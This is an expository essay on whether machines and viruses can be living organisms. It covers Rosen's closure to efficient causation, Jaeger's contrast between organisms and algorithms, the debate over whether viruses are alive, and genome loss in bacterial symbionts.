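Varela, Maturana and a colleague published a computer model of autopoiesis in 1974, in which simulated particles on a grid formed a closed membrane and replaced its broken links. Briscoe and Dini report that the program relied on an undocumented rule about which particles could bond, and they take this as a sign that no computer can simulate autopoiesis. This inference is weak, because the omission shows only that the model's description was incomplete. Their main reason for the claim comes from the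 theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who thought he had proved that no machine can have the self-producing organisation of a living thing.

### Rosen's loop of maps

Rosen began with enzymes. The enzyme glucokinase, for example, takes glucose and the energy-carrying molecule ATP and turns them into two other molecules. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, explain that Rosen treated an enzyme as a mathematical map, a rule that takes each input to an output. He then combined all of a cell's enzymes into one large map for its whole metabolism:

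f : A → B

Here A is the set of possible inputs and B the set of possible products. Enzymes wear out, so the cell also has to keep making new ones from the products of its metabolism. Rosen called this "repair" and represented it with a second map:

Φ : B → H(A, B)

H(A, B) is the set of all maps from A to B, meaning all possible metabolisms. Given a product b of the cell's metabolism, Φ returns the metabolism f that the cell needs. Letelier and colleagues prefer the name "replacement", because the cell makes new enzymes instead of mending old ones.

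Whatever carries out Φ will also wear out. A further system could replace it, but that system would need replacing too, and so on forever. Rosen's way out was a third map, which produces Φ from f:

β : H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)), with β(f) = Φ

Rosen looked for β among the metabolism's own products, so that he wouldn't need another map to produce it. He proposed that a product b can act as a map that takes any Φ to the value Φ(b), which is f. The inverse of this map takes f to Φ, which is what β has to do.

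The rule can be reversed only if exactly one Φ satisfies Φ(b) = f, which is a severe restriction. Suppose that B has two elements and there are four possible metabolisms. Φ assigns one of the four to each element of B, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 candidates. Requiring Φ(b) = f fixes the value at one element and leaves four choices for the other, so four candidates remain instead of one. Letelier and colleagues found that the set of permitted maps has to be far smaller than Rosen assumed, and they gave the first mathematical example that works. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) concludes that β does not follow from the other two maps, so Rosen has to add it as an assumption about living things.

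*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* gives the scheme a chemical form. Two substances from outside, S and T, combine into ST with the help of a catalyst, STU, which speeds up the reaction without being used up. The system makes STU from ST and a third outside substance, U, so STU helps to make one of its own ingredients. The system must keep replacing STU because it breaks down, and growth would dilute it even if it didn't.

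Rosen described such systems as "closed to efficient causation", borrowing the idea of an efficient cause from Aristotle. The material cause of a statue is the marble and its efficient cause is the sculptor. In a cell, nutrients are material causes and enzymes are efficient causes. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all its own efficient causes, even though its raw materials come from outside. Rosen held that all organisms, and only organisms, have this property. His scheme leaves out the membrane, as *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out, so it captures less of a cell than autopoiesis does.

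Taken strictly, the self-production condition would exclude people. Two human enzymes work only with vitamin B12, which the human body cannot make, so part of the machinery that produces the body comes from food. A defender of the condition could count vitamins as raw materials, but would then have to say how much of an enzyme an organism may take in ready-made.

### Why Rosen thought no machine could have such a loop

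Rosen used "machine" in a technical sense. Roughly, he meant a system that a finite list of states describes completely and that a computer can therefore simulate. His proof, in the book *Life Itself* (1991), uses a slightly different loop, in which f makes Φ as well as B. Chu and Ho (2006), in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

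1. A machine is the sum of its parts, and each of its functions belongs to a particular part.
2. In the loop, f has two functions, turning A into B and making Φ. If the system is a machine, f must therefore consist of two parts, one for each function.
3. Φ now has two things to make, so it must also consist of two parts.
4. Something has to make both parts of Φ, which requires further divisions, and these never end.
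5. A machine has only finitely many parts, so no machine can contain the loop.

Chu and Ho reject the first step, because functions do not belong to particular parts even in systems that Rosen counts as machines. Their example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules, which in some cases can run any computer program. If a machine runs in the left half of such a grid and the right half is blank, some cell on the left helps to carry out one of the machine's functions. If the machine is moved to the right half and the left half is blank, that cell still has a state but no longer performs any function. Whether a part performs a function therefore depends on what surrounds it, just as a gear does nothing useful on a workbench. Rosen's proof thus shows at most that organisms lack a property that machines also lack.

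The second step is also doubtful, since burning fuel in a car's engine both turns the wheels and warms the cabin. Chu and Ho conclude only that Rosen did not prove that life in a computer is impossible.

*In defense of mechanism* (Wells, 2006) says that machines are full of closed causal loops. Wells cites the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that mathematicians use to define computation. Its head reads and writes symbols on a tape, and what it writes can affect what it reads later, and so what it does next. This is a causal loop, but the head doesn't make another head. The example refutes Rosen's broad claim that machines contain no closed causal loops, but not the narrower claim that no machine makes all its own working parts.

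### Programs that write one another

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered Rosen by solving his equations. With a product B in the role of β, the loop becomes:

f(A) = B, Φ(B) = f, B(f) = Φ

Each of f, Φ and B has to be both a function and something that another function acts on. The lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can compute, allows this. Substituting the first and third equations into the second leaves an equation with f as the only unknown:

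f = (f(A)(f))(f(A))

If we write the right-hand side as G(f), the equation requires an f that G leaves unchanged. The lambda calculus has an operator, Y, that produces one for any G, because G(YG) = YG. So f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. In programming terms, f outputs a program B, which outputs a program Φ, which outputs f. Mossio and colleagues call this "a quite ordinary circularity in functional programming". The infinite regress that worried Rosen is familiar to programmers, because a short program can describe a process that never ends.

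Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's loop leaves out time, and argues that including it makes the proof invalid. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, regard it as uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts, but say that Rosen's denial that computers can simulate organisms "has led to much argument". In *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues, including Cárdenas, describe running a simple version of Rosen's system on a computer. Their simulation shows that a closed loop does not in itself prevent simulation, though simulating one small network does not prove that computers can simulate every organism.

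Mossio and colleagues nevertheless agree with Rosen that simulating closure is different from having it. Their programs write one another, but the computer that runs them does not build its own processor, so the real producer is still outside the loop.

This is a real difference between a cell and a computer program, but it does not extend to all possible machines, because an automated factory would make physical parts out of metal. If such a factory were closed in Rosen's sense, he would have to say either that machines can be closed or that the factory was not a machine. The second answer would make the difference true by definition. *Genealogies of organizational closure*, which sides with Rosen, says that this circular dynamic "cannot occur in non-living natural systems". Even if that is true of rocks and storms, it does not settle whether the dynamic can occur in artefacts.

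### Jaeger's three differences between organisms and algorithms

Jaeger applies these ideas to AI. He compares organisms with algorithms, which he defines as precise sequences of logical or mathematical operations, and finds three fundamental differences.

An organism manufactures itself, and so has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. An algorithm depends on people for its instructions, its computer and its target. Jaeger, citing Mossio and colleagues, accepts that programs can imitate autopoiesis. He adds that every such imitation must be incomplete, but for this he relies partly on Rosen's disputed mathematics.

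*Embodiment.* Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. Cells have no such separation. DNA carries instructions for making enzymes, and some of those enzymes read and copy the DNA. It is as if a Turing machine's tape contained the instructions for building the head that reads it. The comparison is incomplete, because how a protein folds depends not only on the DNA but also on physical conditions that the whole cell maintains.

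Jaeger says an algorithm operates in a "small world", where every problem comes with a defined starting point, a goal and a set of possible steps. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and they first have to work out what the problem is. He thinks no algorithm can do this in general, because searching for a solution requires a list of the relevant features of the situation. Finding those features takes another search, which requires its own list, and so on.

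The argument about relevance would rule out bacteria as well as computer programs. Jaeger says that even a bacterium copes with the problem, because it has evolved mechanisms that tell food from poison. But the bacterium doesn't complete the endless series of searches either. It inherits a response that worked for its ancestors. If natural selection can give a bacterium dispositions that get round the problem, training might do the same for a program. Jaeger would answer that nothing matters to the program for its own sake. That may be true, but it concerns the program's goals, not whether the program can find what is relevant to a goal someone has given it.

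### Goals and abilities

Jaeger's claims about algorithms' goals and abilities need separate tests. He claims that an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else and cannot have ends of its own. He also claims that algorithms "cannot compete with us" at tasks that need common sense, involve ambiguous or ill-defined problems, or require a new way of looking at things. He infers that artificial superintelligence is "an unrealistic myth".

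The ability claim does not follow from the goal claim. A chess program beats every human player without wanting to win, so a system can be very capable at pursuing a goal set from outside. How far this extends beyond games is an empirical question, and much of the evidence is newer than Jaeger's paper.

AI has since helped to solve open problems in mathematics, including several that Paul Erdős posed. These results don't contradict Jaeger's distinction between small and large worlds. He had already listed long mathematical proofs among the tasks where algorithms outperform people, and a mathematical conjecture is about as well defined as a problem can be, since a computer can check whether a proof is correct. The results do show that achievements most people would call creative are possible in a small world.

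Longer practical tasks are a better test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it put this length at about an hour for the best model, mostly on software tasks, and later models have reached several hours. Nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter in a software project of that size. A model that finishes one has to decide repeatedly what is relevant, which Jaeger argues algorithms cannot do in general.

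These tasks are still tidier than Jaeger's large world, because they have clear aims and a computer can usually score the results. Getting better at them also does not mean that AI matches people. But Jaeger thought the obstacle lay in the architecture of algorithms, so larger models and more data would not help. Steady progress on longer tasks is hard to reconcile with that view, so his claim about ability now looks overstated.

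He could reply that the models only mimic intelligence, but that is a different claim. "Cannot compete" is about performance, and a model that mimics intelligence well enough can compete.

The claim about goals holds up better. A model that completes a long software project is still doing a task that someone set, and no benchmark score, however high, would show that it has an interest in its own survival. A system without goals of its own could still do harm while pursuing a goal it got from outside.

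### Programs that cannot leave their hardware

Jaeger's point about embodiment can be challenged from both biology and engineering. Biologists have partly separated a cell's "software" from its "hardware", and engineers can design computers in which the two are hard to separate.

In a footnote, Nicholson describes a 2010 experiment in which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a synthetic copy of a natural genome and put it into a cell whose own genome they had removed. The new genome needed a cell that could read it, just as software needs a compatible computer. A genome's sequence can also be stored in a database indefinitely, like any other file. Jaeger observes that people can store, erase and reload an algorithm without affecting how well it works, and contrasts this with an organism's struggle to stay alive. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it is between abstract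 instructions and a living body. An algorithm is more like a genome sequence, and the proper counterpart of a living cell is a running computer, which uses energy and wears out.

The challenge from engineering is "mortal computation", a term that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton introduced in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Manufacturers make digital chips behave identically so that the same program works on any of them. This precision takes energy and money. Hinton suggested giving it up for some purposes and using cheap, low-power analogue hardware in which every device is slightly different. Each device would learn to do its task using its own quirks. The learned settings would be useless on any other device, so the program would die with its hardware. A new device could acquire the old one's skills only by learning to imitate its responses.

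A mortal computer's program would depend on one particular chip, so the computer would lack the separation of software from hardware that Jaeger regards as typical of machines. That separation is therefore a design choice rather than a requirement. It also comes in degrees, since some devices tolerate settings learned elsewhere better than others. Jaeger describes neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of nervous systems in hardware, as "a tiny first step" away from the separation. He would reasonably add that a mortal computer still does not make itself. A factory would make its chip, and the program could not build another when that chip failed.

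In a cell, the instructions depend on the body that carries them out and also help to build it. In Hinton's mortal computation, the instructions depend on the hardware but don't help to build it. Helping to build the body is the part that matters for Nicholson and Rosen. To do that, Jaeger says, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals. He thinks this would need far more flexible materials than engineers have now and that nobody is likely to manage it soon, but that forecast doesn't show that a machine could never do it.

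## Are viruses alive?

Viruses have genes and evolve, but a cell has to make every part of them, so they lack the self-production that Maturana, Varela and Rosen took to be the mark of an organism. According to Science News' *Are viruses alive, not alive or something in between?*, most scientists consider viruses non-living. The public mostly disagrees. About 80% of participants in *Scientific and Folk Theories of Viral Transmission* said that the viruses that cause COVID-19 and colds are alive.

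Part of the dispute is about whether "virus" refers to the particle that travels between cells, the infected cell, or the whole repeating cycle.

### One virus from particle to particle

In 1892 the Russian botanist Dmitri Ivanovsky passed sap from diseased tobacco plants through a filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, and the sap stayed infectious. The cause was tobacco mosaic virus. *Viruses Defined by the Position of the Virosphere within the Replicator Space* (Koonin, Dolja and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the standard example of a virus.

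Its virion, the inert particle outside a cell, is a rod-shaped protein coat around a single strand of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. The RNA is about 6,000 units long and encodes only four proteins. Two of them, one a longer version of the other, copy the RNA. The third forms the coat, and the fourth, called the movement protein, helps the virus spread through the plant.

The virion can enter a tobacco cell only through damage, such as a scratch from a garden tool. Once inside, the RNA comes out of its coat and reaches the cell's ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in all cells. The ribosomes read the viral RNA much as they read the cell's own messages, and build viral proteins. Some of these proteins copy the RNA, and others stick to the copies to form new rods.

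| Stage | What the virus supplies | What the plant supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a cell | RNA and coat, made in an earlier host cell | Nothing |
| Entry | Nothing active | A wound |
| Making proteins | RNA that works as instructions | Ribosomes, raw materials and energy |
| Copying the RNA | Copying enzyme and the RNA to copy | Raw materials, energy and internal membranes |
| Assembly | RNA and coat proteins that fit together | The ribosomes that built the coat proteins |
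| Spread | Movement protein | Channels between neighbouring cells |

The virus supplies even less than the table suggests. Plant ribosomes built all the proteins in its column, so the virus itself contributes only a genetic sequence.

Other viruses differ mainly in how they enter and leave cells. Many phages, which infect bacteria, release only their DNA into the cell and leave their coats outside. Infection often ends when the cell bursts and releases hundreds or thousands of virions. But some phages insert their DNA into the bacterium's genome, and the bacterium copies it at every division, sometimes for many generations, before any new virions appear.

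Some infectious agents contribute even less to their own replication than viruses do. In 1967 Theodor Diener and William Raymer traced a potato disease to a piece of RNA that turned out to be too short to encode any protein. Diener called it a viroid. A viroid has no coat and no enzymes of its own, so it depends on the plant's enzymes, which recognise its structure and copy it.

### The case against calling viruses alive

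The biologists David Moreira and Purificación López-García argued in 2009 that viruses are not alive because they neither maintain themselves nor evolve by themselves. They imagined a sterile planet with everything that life needs. If someone seeded it with every known virus, the particles would only decay slowly, whereas if every known bacterium were used instead, some would probably survive, multiply and colonise the planet.

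In 2004, the virologists Marc Van Regenmortel and Brian Mahy similarly described viruses as non-living things that lead, at best, "a kind of borrowed life" (quoted in Science News).

The obvious reply is that all life depends on other life. In *Are viruses alive?* (2016), the virologist David Bhella debates Brown, who thinks viruses are not alive. Bhella points out that humans depend on plants and on bacteria that capture nitrogen. He doubts that many species could survive on a planet that had the right chemicals but no other life.

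Bhella is right about this, but people and viruses take different things from other organisms. A person eats a potato and turns it into human tissue, using enzymes and ribosomes that their own cells made. In Rosen's terms, people get material causes from other organisms, while a virus also gets nearly all its efficient causes from its host. Vitamin B12 is an exception because people need it ready-made, but that is very different from being unable to make any protein without a host.

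The claim about evolution is weaker. Moreira and López-García say that cells evolve viruses, much as people evolve technology, and that viruses do not evolve themselves. Viruses do need cells to evolve, but tobacco mosaic virus encodes the enzyme that copies its RNA, and natural selection often favours viral genes that harm the cell. Krupovic and Koonin (2026), in *Organization and evolution of the virosphere and the replicator space*, describe small viral proteins that disable the immune systems of bacteria. It would be odd to say that bacteria evolved proteins that help to kill them.

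Moreira and López-García have a better argument against using evolution as a test for life. They say that if the ability to evolve were enough, computer viruses that mutated and spread would be alive too, which few people would accept. Brown has a similar worry about plasmids, which are loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another.

### Is the infected cell the real virus?

Forterre (2021), in *Giant Viruses and the Tree of Life*, replies that Moreira and López-García have confused viruses with virions. He builds on an idea of the virologist Jean-Michel Claverie, who studied mimivirus, a giant virus that infects amoebae. Inside the amoeba, mimivirus DNA directs the building of a compartment as large as the cell's nucleus, where the DNA is copied out of reach of the cell's defences. Claverie suggested that this "viral factory" was the actual virus, and that virions were like spores or gametes.

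Viruses of bacteria, called phages, usually have no separate factory, so Forterre extended the idea to the whole infected cell, which he calls a virocell. He argues that its metabolism no longer belongs to the original cell because all of it goes into making virions. For example, Krupovic and Koonin report that many phages that infect photosynthetic bacteria carry genes for the bacteria's light-harvesting machinery, which keep the cell supplied with energy while it makes new phages. A virocell takes in nutrients, uses energy and builds proteins, so if the virocell is the virus, the virus has a metabolism.

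Moreira and López-García object that an organism cannot include part of another organism. Otherwise, they say, a tapeworm would consist of the worm and the person it lives in. They add that no virus has all the genes needed to build a viral factory.

The comparison with spores also has a weakness, because a virion never had a metabolism to stop. A bacterial spore contains the ribosomes and enzymes it needs to restart its metabolism, and a dried tardigrade needs only water and suitable conditions to do the same. A virion may be just as inactive, but it depends on a host cell's ribosomes.

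Another difficulty is that when a virocell spends its resources on virions and then bursts, it is producing something other than itself, at least in its last hours, so by then it is hardly autopoietic. A bacterium with a dormant phage in its genome does keep producing itself, but it did that before the phage arrived. The virocell is alive in both cases, but that does not show that the virus is alive.

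Forterre saw that the virocell concept would not settle the question. *To be or not to be alive* (2016) discusses organelles, the compartments inside cells. Some descend from bacteria that once lived independently, and it is unclear whether these count as living organisms. Forterre proposes to avoid the problem by calling any biological entity alive if it actively participates in the process of life. This definition includes viruses, but it also seems to include plasmids and perhaps single enzymes, so it no longer distinguishes organisms from other biological entities.

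### Viruses as processes

Dupré and Guttinger argue in *Viruses as Living Processes* that a virus is a process that passes through a cycle of stages, and they reject the choice between particle and cell. They distinguish processes, which last only while something actively maintains them, from things, which persist by default. The virion is one stage of the cycle and stays stable for a while, but explaining why there are so many virions requires describing the other stages.

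Dupré and Guttinger argue that viruses are part of larger living systems. Phages bind to the mucus that lines animals' bodies, where they kill invading bacteria. Up to 8% of the human genome comes from retroviruses, which insert their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. Whether a virus helps or harms its host depends on the setting. They conclude that there are good reasons to call viruses living.

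Those who see viruses as processes are right that a description of the virion alone leaves out most of what a virus is. But being a process is not enough for life, since a flame is also a process. Being useful to an organism is not enough either, since stomach acid helps us by killing bacteria and is not alive. And by their own distinction between things and processes, a virion on a laboratory shelf looks like a thing, because it persists without any upkeep. The active maintenance takes place during the stage inside cells, and the cells do most of it.

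### Replicators, from selfish to cooperative

In *Are viruses alive?*, the biologists Eugene Koonin and Petro Starokadomskyy say that the answer depends entirely on an arbitrary definition of life, so they think arguing about it is a waste of time. They prefer to ask where viruses belong among replicators, a group that also includes genes.

Koonin and colleagues arrange biological replicators on a scale from selfish to cooperative. Viruses that burst their hosts are at the selfish end. Phages that can lie dormant in a bacterium's genome are nearer the middle, because they do well when the bacterium does well. The genomes of cells, which Koonin and colleagues call "the ultimate mutualist replicators", are at the cooperative end. This scale measures how a replicator affects its host, so it doesn't directly show whether viruses are alive.

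The replicator account does explain why viruses are everywhere. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson argue from thought experiments that parasites will arise in any system of simple replicators. Suppose that some molecules in a pool encode an enzyme that copies every molecule it meets. A shorter molecule without the enzyme's gene benefits from the enzyme but does not help to make it. If the short molecule doubles twice in the time that a full-length one doubles once, then after ten doublings of the full-length molecules, the ratio of short to full-length ones will have risen by a factor of

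2²⁰ / 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A pool without parasites is therefore unstable, because one cheat is enough to start the process. Real systems can limit the damage, for example with immune defences, but the parasites persist.

Krupovic and Koonin add a distinction between replicators and reproducers. A reproducer, such as a bacterium, grows and divides, so there is an unbroken physical connection between parent and offspring. A virus is a replicator. When it infects a cell, its particle usually comes apart and the cell builds new particles from scratch, so only the information has to pass from parent to offspring. Krupovic and Koonin conclude that viruses "cannot be legitimately considered life forms". That is hard to reconcile with Koonin's earlier view that the question of whether viruses are alive has no substance, unless "life form" here just means "reproducer".

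Physical continuity with a parent distinguishes cells from viruses, but life probably doesn't require it. If chemists assembled a cell from scratch, it would have no parent, yet few people would deny that it was alive if it fed, repaired itself and divided. Its ability to grow and divide seems to be what matters, and it has that ability because it makes its own parts.

### What giant viruses changed

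In 1992 researchers found a microbe living in amoebae and took it for a bacterium. They recognised it as a virus, mimivirus, only in 2003. Its particles are about 750 nanometres long, large enough to see with an ordinary microscope, and amoebae swallow them as they would bacteria. Its genome has 1.2 million base pairs and about 1,000 genes. Krupovic and Koonin report that the largest known viral genomes now exceed 4 million base pairs, more than many bacteria have.

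These discoveries ended the idea that viruses are simply smaller than cells or have fewer genes. *Eukaryogenesis* points out that mimivirus and the bacterium *Rickettsia bellii* can multiply in the same amoeba and have genomes of similar size, yet biologists call only the bacterium alive. One reason to treat them differently is that the bacterium, unlike mimivirus, has its own ribosomes and multiplies by dividing.

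Protein production was the other traditional boundary between viruses and living things. Tupanvirus, found in Brazil and related to mimivirus, has genes for every kind of component in the cell's protein-making system except the ribosome itself. *Giant DNA viruses encode a hallmark translation initiation complex of eukaryotic life* (2026) shows that giant viruses use some of these genes. In amoebae and other cells with a nucleus, a group of proteins called IF4F attaches to the front end of a messenger RNA and helps a ribosome start translating it. Giant viruses encode their own version, which replaces the host's version on the host's ribosomes and favours viral messenger RNAs. The virus cannot multiply properly without it. According to Harvard Medical School, where the work was done, the viral version also helps to make the virion's structural proteins late in infection and keeps working under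 stresses that would badly impair most viruses of mammals.

The discovery shows that viruses can control protein production in more detail than biologists had thought. But the amoeba still provides the ribosomes and most of the metabolism that supplies them.

Some biologists proposed that giant viruses were a fourth domain of life, alongside bacteria, archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and amoebae. They based this on family trees of genes that giant viruses share with cells. *Informational Gene Phylogenies Do Not Support a Fourth Domain of Life* rejects the proposal, and Krupovic and Koonin say the viruses picked up their protein-making genes from hosts at several different times. Forterre thinks genes also moved from viruses to cells, possibly including the genes for two of the three main enzymes eukaryotes use to read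 their DNA. None of this settles whether viruses are alive, because a cell made from scratch would be alive but have no place on the family tree, and a lifeless molecule could have a very long ancestry.

Giant viruses also have parasites. A virophage is a small virus, with about 20 genes in the known examples, that multiplies only in cells that a giant virus has infected. It uses the giant virus's machinery to copy its own genes, and the giant virus then produces misshapen virions. Some virophages protect populations of amoebae by holding back the giant virus. Forterre asks how a virus could be ill if it were not alive. One answer is that the virophage disrupts production, which can also happen to a lifeless thing, such as a printing press that turns out spoiled pages when someone interferes with it.

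A few giant viruses challenge the idea that virions are inert. Koonin and colleagues mention pandoraviruses, whose particles can keep protons more concentrated on one side of a membrane than on the other. Cells store energy this way. The particle may therefore be doing something, but a battery also stores energy without being alive, and storing energy is not the same as using it to build and replace parts.

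Krupovic and Koonin predict that even a virus with its own ribosomes would remain a replicator. They call the barrier between replicators and reproducers "impenetrable" because nothing seems to have crossed it in over 4 billion years. This is good evidence that crossing it is hard. To show a difference in kind, they would also have to rule out a series of small steps in which a virus acquired ribosomes, then a metabolism, and finally a particle that stayed whole inside its host, grew and divided. No known virus is close to this, but they don't show that it is impossible.

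### What the definitions of life imply

The five families of definitions give different answers for the virion and the infected cell:

| Family | Virion | Infected cell |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Not alive: it lasts without a supply of energy | Alive, as it was before infection |
| Chemoton | Not alive: it has a template and sometimes a membrane, but no metabolism | Alive while all three parts work together |
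| Autopoietic | Not alive: it makes none of its parts | Alive if it keeps renewing itself, doubtful once it makes only virions |
| Darwinian | Not alive under NASA's wording, because it does not sustain itself | Self-sustaining for a time, but it often dies without dividing |
| Cluster or graded | Has few of the usual features | Has most of them |

No family of definitions clearly counts the virion as alive, and all of them can count at least some infected cells as alive, which is unsurprising because an infected cell is a cell. Whether that cell's life belongs to the virus is a harder question, and none of the definitions provides a way to divide an infected cell between the virus and its host.

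Darwinian definitions of life come closest to including viruses. NASA's definition requires a self-sustaining system, and a virus meets that requirement only if its host counts as part of the system. Without the requirement, populations of viruses qualify easily. Bhella roughly drops it when he defines life as a coherent collection of genes that can replicate in the niche where they evolved. His definition treats the cell as the virus's environment, much as a forest is a deer's. But a cell also builds new viruses, which a forest does not do for deer. Plasmids appear to meet his definition too.

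Under the cluster approach, Abbott and Persson group viruses with non-living things. That result depends on whether they scored the virion, which does not feed or grow, or the infected cell, which does both.

The most accurate answer seems to be that a virion is not alive, an infected cell is, and a virus is an evolving lineage that passes through both. Koonin and Starokadomskyy are right that someone who knows this and still asks whether a virus is "really" alive is mostly asking how to use a word. But making one's own parts is still different from having a host make them, whatever people call the difference.

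### Is a virion a machine?

If a virion is not an organism, it might be a machine. Its parts work together, and it can be frozen for years and still work when conditions are right. Nicholson's contrast between organisms and machines provides two tests of this idea.

Like a machine, a virion does not maintain itself. Claverie and his colleague Chantal Abergel made this part of their definition of a virus. As Koonin and colleagues report that definition, a virus spreads by means of an inert structure "the maintenance of which does not require energy". The coat does not produce the RNA, and neither repairs the other. Damage from sunlight or heat accumulates until the particle stops working, just as rust accumulates on a parked car.

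Purpose is harder to assess. Unlike an organism in Nicholson's account, a virion does not work to preserve itself, since a successful infection usually takes it apart. But it does not serve a maker or user either, since the infected cell that made it gains nothing from it and may well have died making it.

Natural selection explains the functions of a virion's parts better than Nicholson's answer about the salmon does. In that answer, reproduction continues a self-producing organisation, but what continues from one virion to the next is not self-producing. The coat protects the RNA because earlier viruses with protective coats left more copies. The virion's parts can therefore have functions even though the virion as a whole has neither a purpose of its own nor a maker with a purpose in mind.

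Some particles that closely resemble virions do benefit their makers. Certain bacteria use genes inherited from ancient phages to build gene transfer agents, which look like phages but carry random pieces of the bacteria's own DNA to neighbouring cells. Krupovic and Koonin report that this DNA can help damaged cells repair their genomes. People also build such particles. Some vaccines use modified virions to deliver a gene into human cells, and these virions are machines in the ordinary sense.

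A vaccine particle and the wild virion it came from may have nearly the same structure and need no upkeep. The vaccine particle is a machine because people designed it for a job. So a lack of self-maintenance does not by itself make something a machine, and some things with working parts are neither organisms nor machines.

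## How much can a parasite lose and still be an organism?

Like viruses, many bacteria and some relatives of fungi can multiply only in or on a living host. Over millions of years they have lost genes that their free-living ancestors had. Some are obligate parasites, which harm the host they need to complete their life cycle. Others give the host something it needs. Biologists call both kinds symbionts and still count most of them as organisms, so they are a harder test than viruses for the claim that organisms make and maintain themselves.

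### Why genomes shrink inside hosts

A gene lasts only if natural selection keeps removing the copies that mutations break. Suppose a bacterium that makes histidine, one of the 20 amino acids in proteins, moves into a host cell that supplies it. A mutation that breaks a gene for making it now does no harm. Bacteria lose stretches of DNA by accident more often than they gain them, so the broken gene eventually disappears. The typhus bacterium *Rickettsia prowazekii* seems to be partway through this process. About a quarter of its genome codes for nothing, and some of that DNA is the remains of genes.

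Selection also gets worse at protecting genes that are still useful. An insect passes only a small sample of its bacteria to each egg, so the healthiest ones can die out by bad luck. The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new mutation eventually spreads to a whole population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, it is roughly

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the size of the population and s is the mutation's effect on reproduction, which is negative if the mutation is harmful. Take a mutation that reduces reproduction by 0.1%. In a population of 10,000, its chance of taking over is about four in a trillion, while a mutation with no effect has a chance of one in 10,000. In a population of 100, the harmful mutation has a chance of 0.9%, and one with no effect has a chance of 1%. Small populations therefore collect slightly harmful mutations almost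 as fast as harmless ones, and some of those mutations disable useful genes.

Free-living bacteria can sometimes replace a lost gene by picking up DNA from other microbes. A symbiont sealed inside an insect cell rarely encounters other microbes, so its gene losses are usually permanent. Other dependent microbes are less isolated. *Horizontal gene transfer and gene loss drove the divergent evolution* compares 276 genomes of Micrarchaeota, a group of very small archaea. Most lack complete pathways for making membranes, amino acids and the building blocks of DNA, but some seem to have become less dependent on hosts by acquiring genes from other microbes.

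A bacterium can have a small genome without depending on a host. *Pelagibacter*, one of the most common bacteria in the ocean, is free-living, yet has about 1.3 million base pairs of DNA, only slightly more than the typhus bacterium. Its populations are enormous, so chance is unlikely to explain its small genome. Many biologists think selection favours carrying less DNA where nutrients are scarce.

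### From typhus to mitochondria

What a dependent organism loses varies with what its host supplies and, for partners, with what the host needs from them. The figures here are approximate:

| Name | Relation to host | Base pairs | Protein genes | Main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Encephalitozoon intestinalis* (a microsporidian) | Parasite | 2,300,000 | 1,800 | Energy production in mitochondria |
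| *Rickettsia prowazekii* | Parasite | 1,100,000 | 830 | Breaking down sugar, making most amino acids |
| *Chlamydia trachomatis* | Parasite | 1,000,000 | 890 | Making most amino acids and DNA building blocks |
| *Carsonella ruddii* | Partner | 160,000 | 180 | Many genes for copying DNA and making proteins |
| *Tremblaya princeps* | Partner | 139,000 | 121 | Enzymes that prepare amino acids for the ribosome |
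| *Nasuia deltocephalinicola* | Partner | 112,000 | 137 | Making all but two of the amino acids its host needs |
| Human mitochondrion | Part of the cell | 16,600 | 13 | Genes for about 99% of its proteins |

*Rickettsia* and *Chlamydia* take energy from the cells they infect in the form of a molecule called ATP. Cells get energy from ATP by removing one of its three phosphate groups, which leaves ADP. Both parasites have a membrane protein that brings in one ATP from the host and sends out one ADP, which the host turns back into ATP. Both can also make some ATP themselves. Many biologists took *Chlamydia* for a virus until the 1960s, partly because it multiplies only inside cells, but unlike viruses, it has ribosomes and reproduces by dividing.

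Microsporidia are single-celled relatives of fungi that infect insects, fish and people. Their ancestors had working mitochondria, the compartments that make most of the ATP that animal and plant cells use for energy. Microsporidia have only shrunken remnants of mitochondria that do not make ATP, so the parasites import it from the host with proteins whose genes their ancestors probably acquired from bacteria. The genome of the microsporidian *Encephalitozoon* is larger than that of the bacterium *Rickettsia*, but only about a fifth as large as that of baker's yeast.

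The insect symbionts help their hosts, yet they have lost far more genes than these parasites. Plant sap is short of the ten amino acids that sap-feeding insects need and cannot make, so bacteria in the insects' cells make them. In leafhoppers, two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*, do this. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* reports that *Sulcia* has 43 genes for making eight of the ten. *Nasuia* makes the other two.

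*Sulcia* has kept much less of the machinery for its own reproduction. The strains in this group of leafhoppers have only three genes for copying and repairing DNA, and only eight of the enzymes that attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to the ribosome. Cells normally use about 20 of these enzymes, one for each amino acid, so *Sulcia* presumably gets some of them from the insect or uses one enzyme for several amino acids.

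*Carsonella*, which also lives in sap-feeding insects, lacks almost half the genes that biologists had thought a bacterium needed. Researchers therefore suggested that it is turning into an organelle, according to Scientific American's *Tiny Genome May Reflect Organelle in the Making*. Quanta Magazine's *Tiny Genomes May Offer Clues to First Plants and Animals* (2013) raises a similar question about *Tremblaya*, which lives in mealybugs and, in some mealybug species, contains another bacterium.

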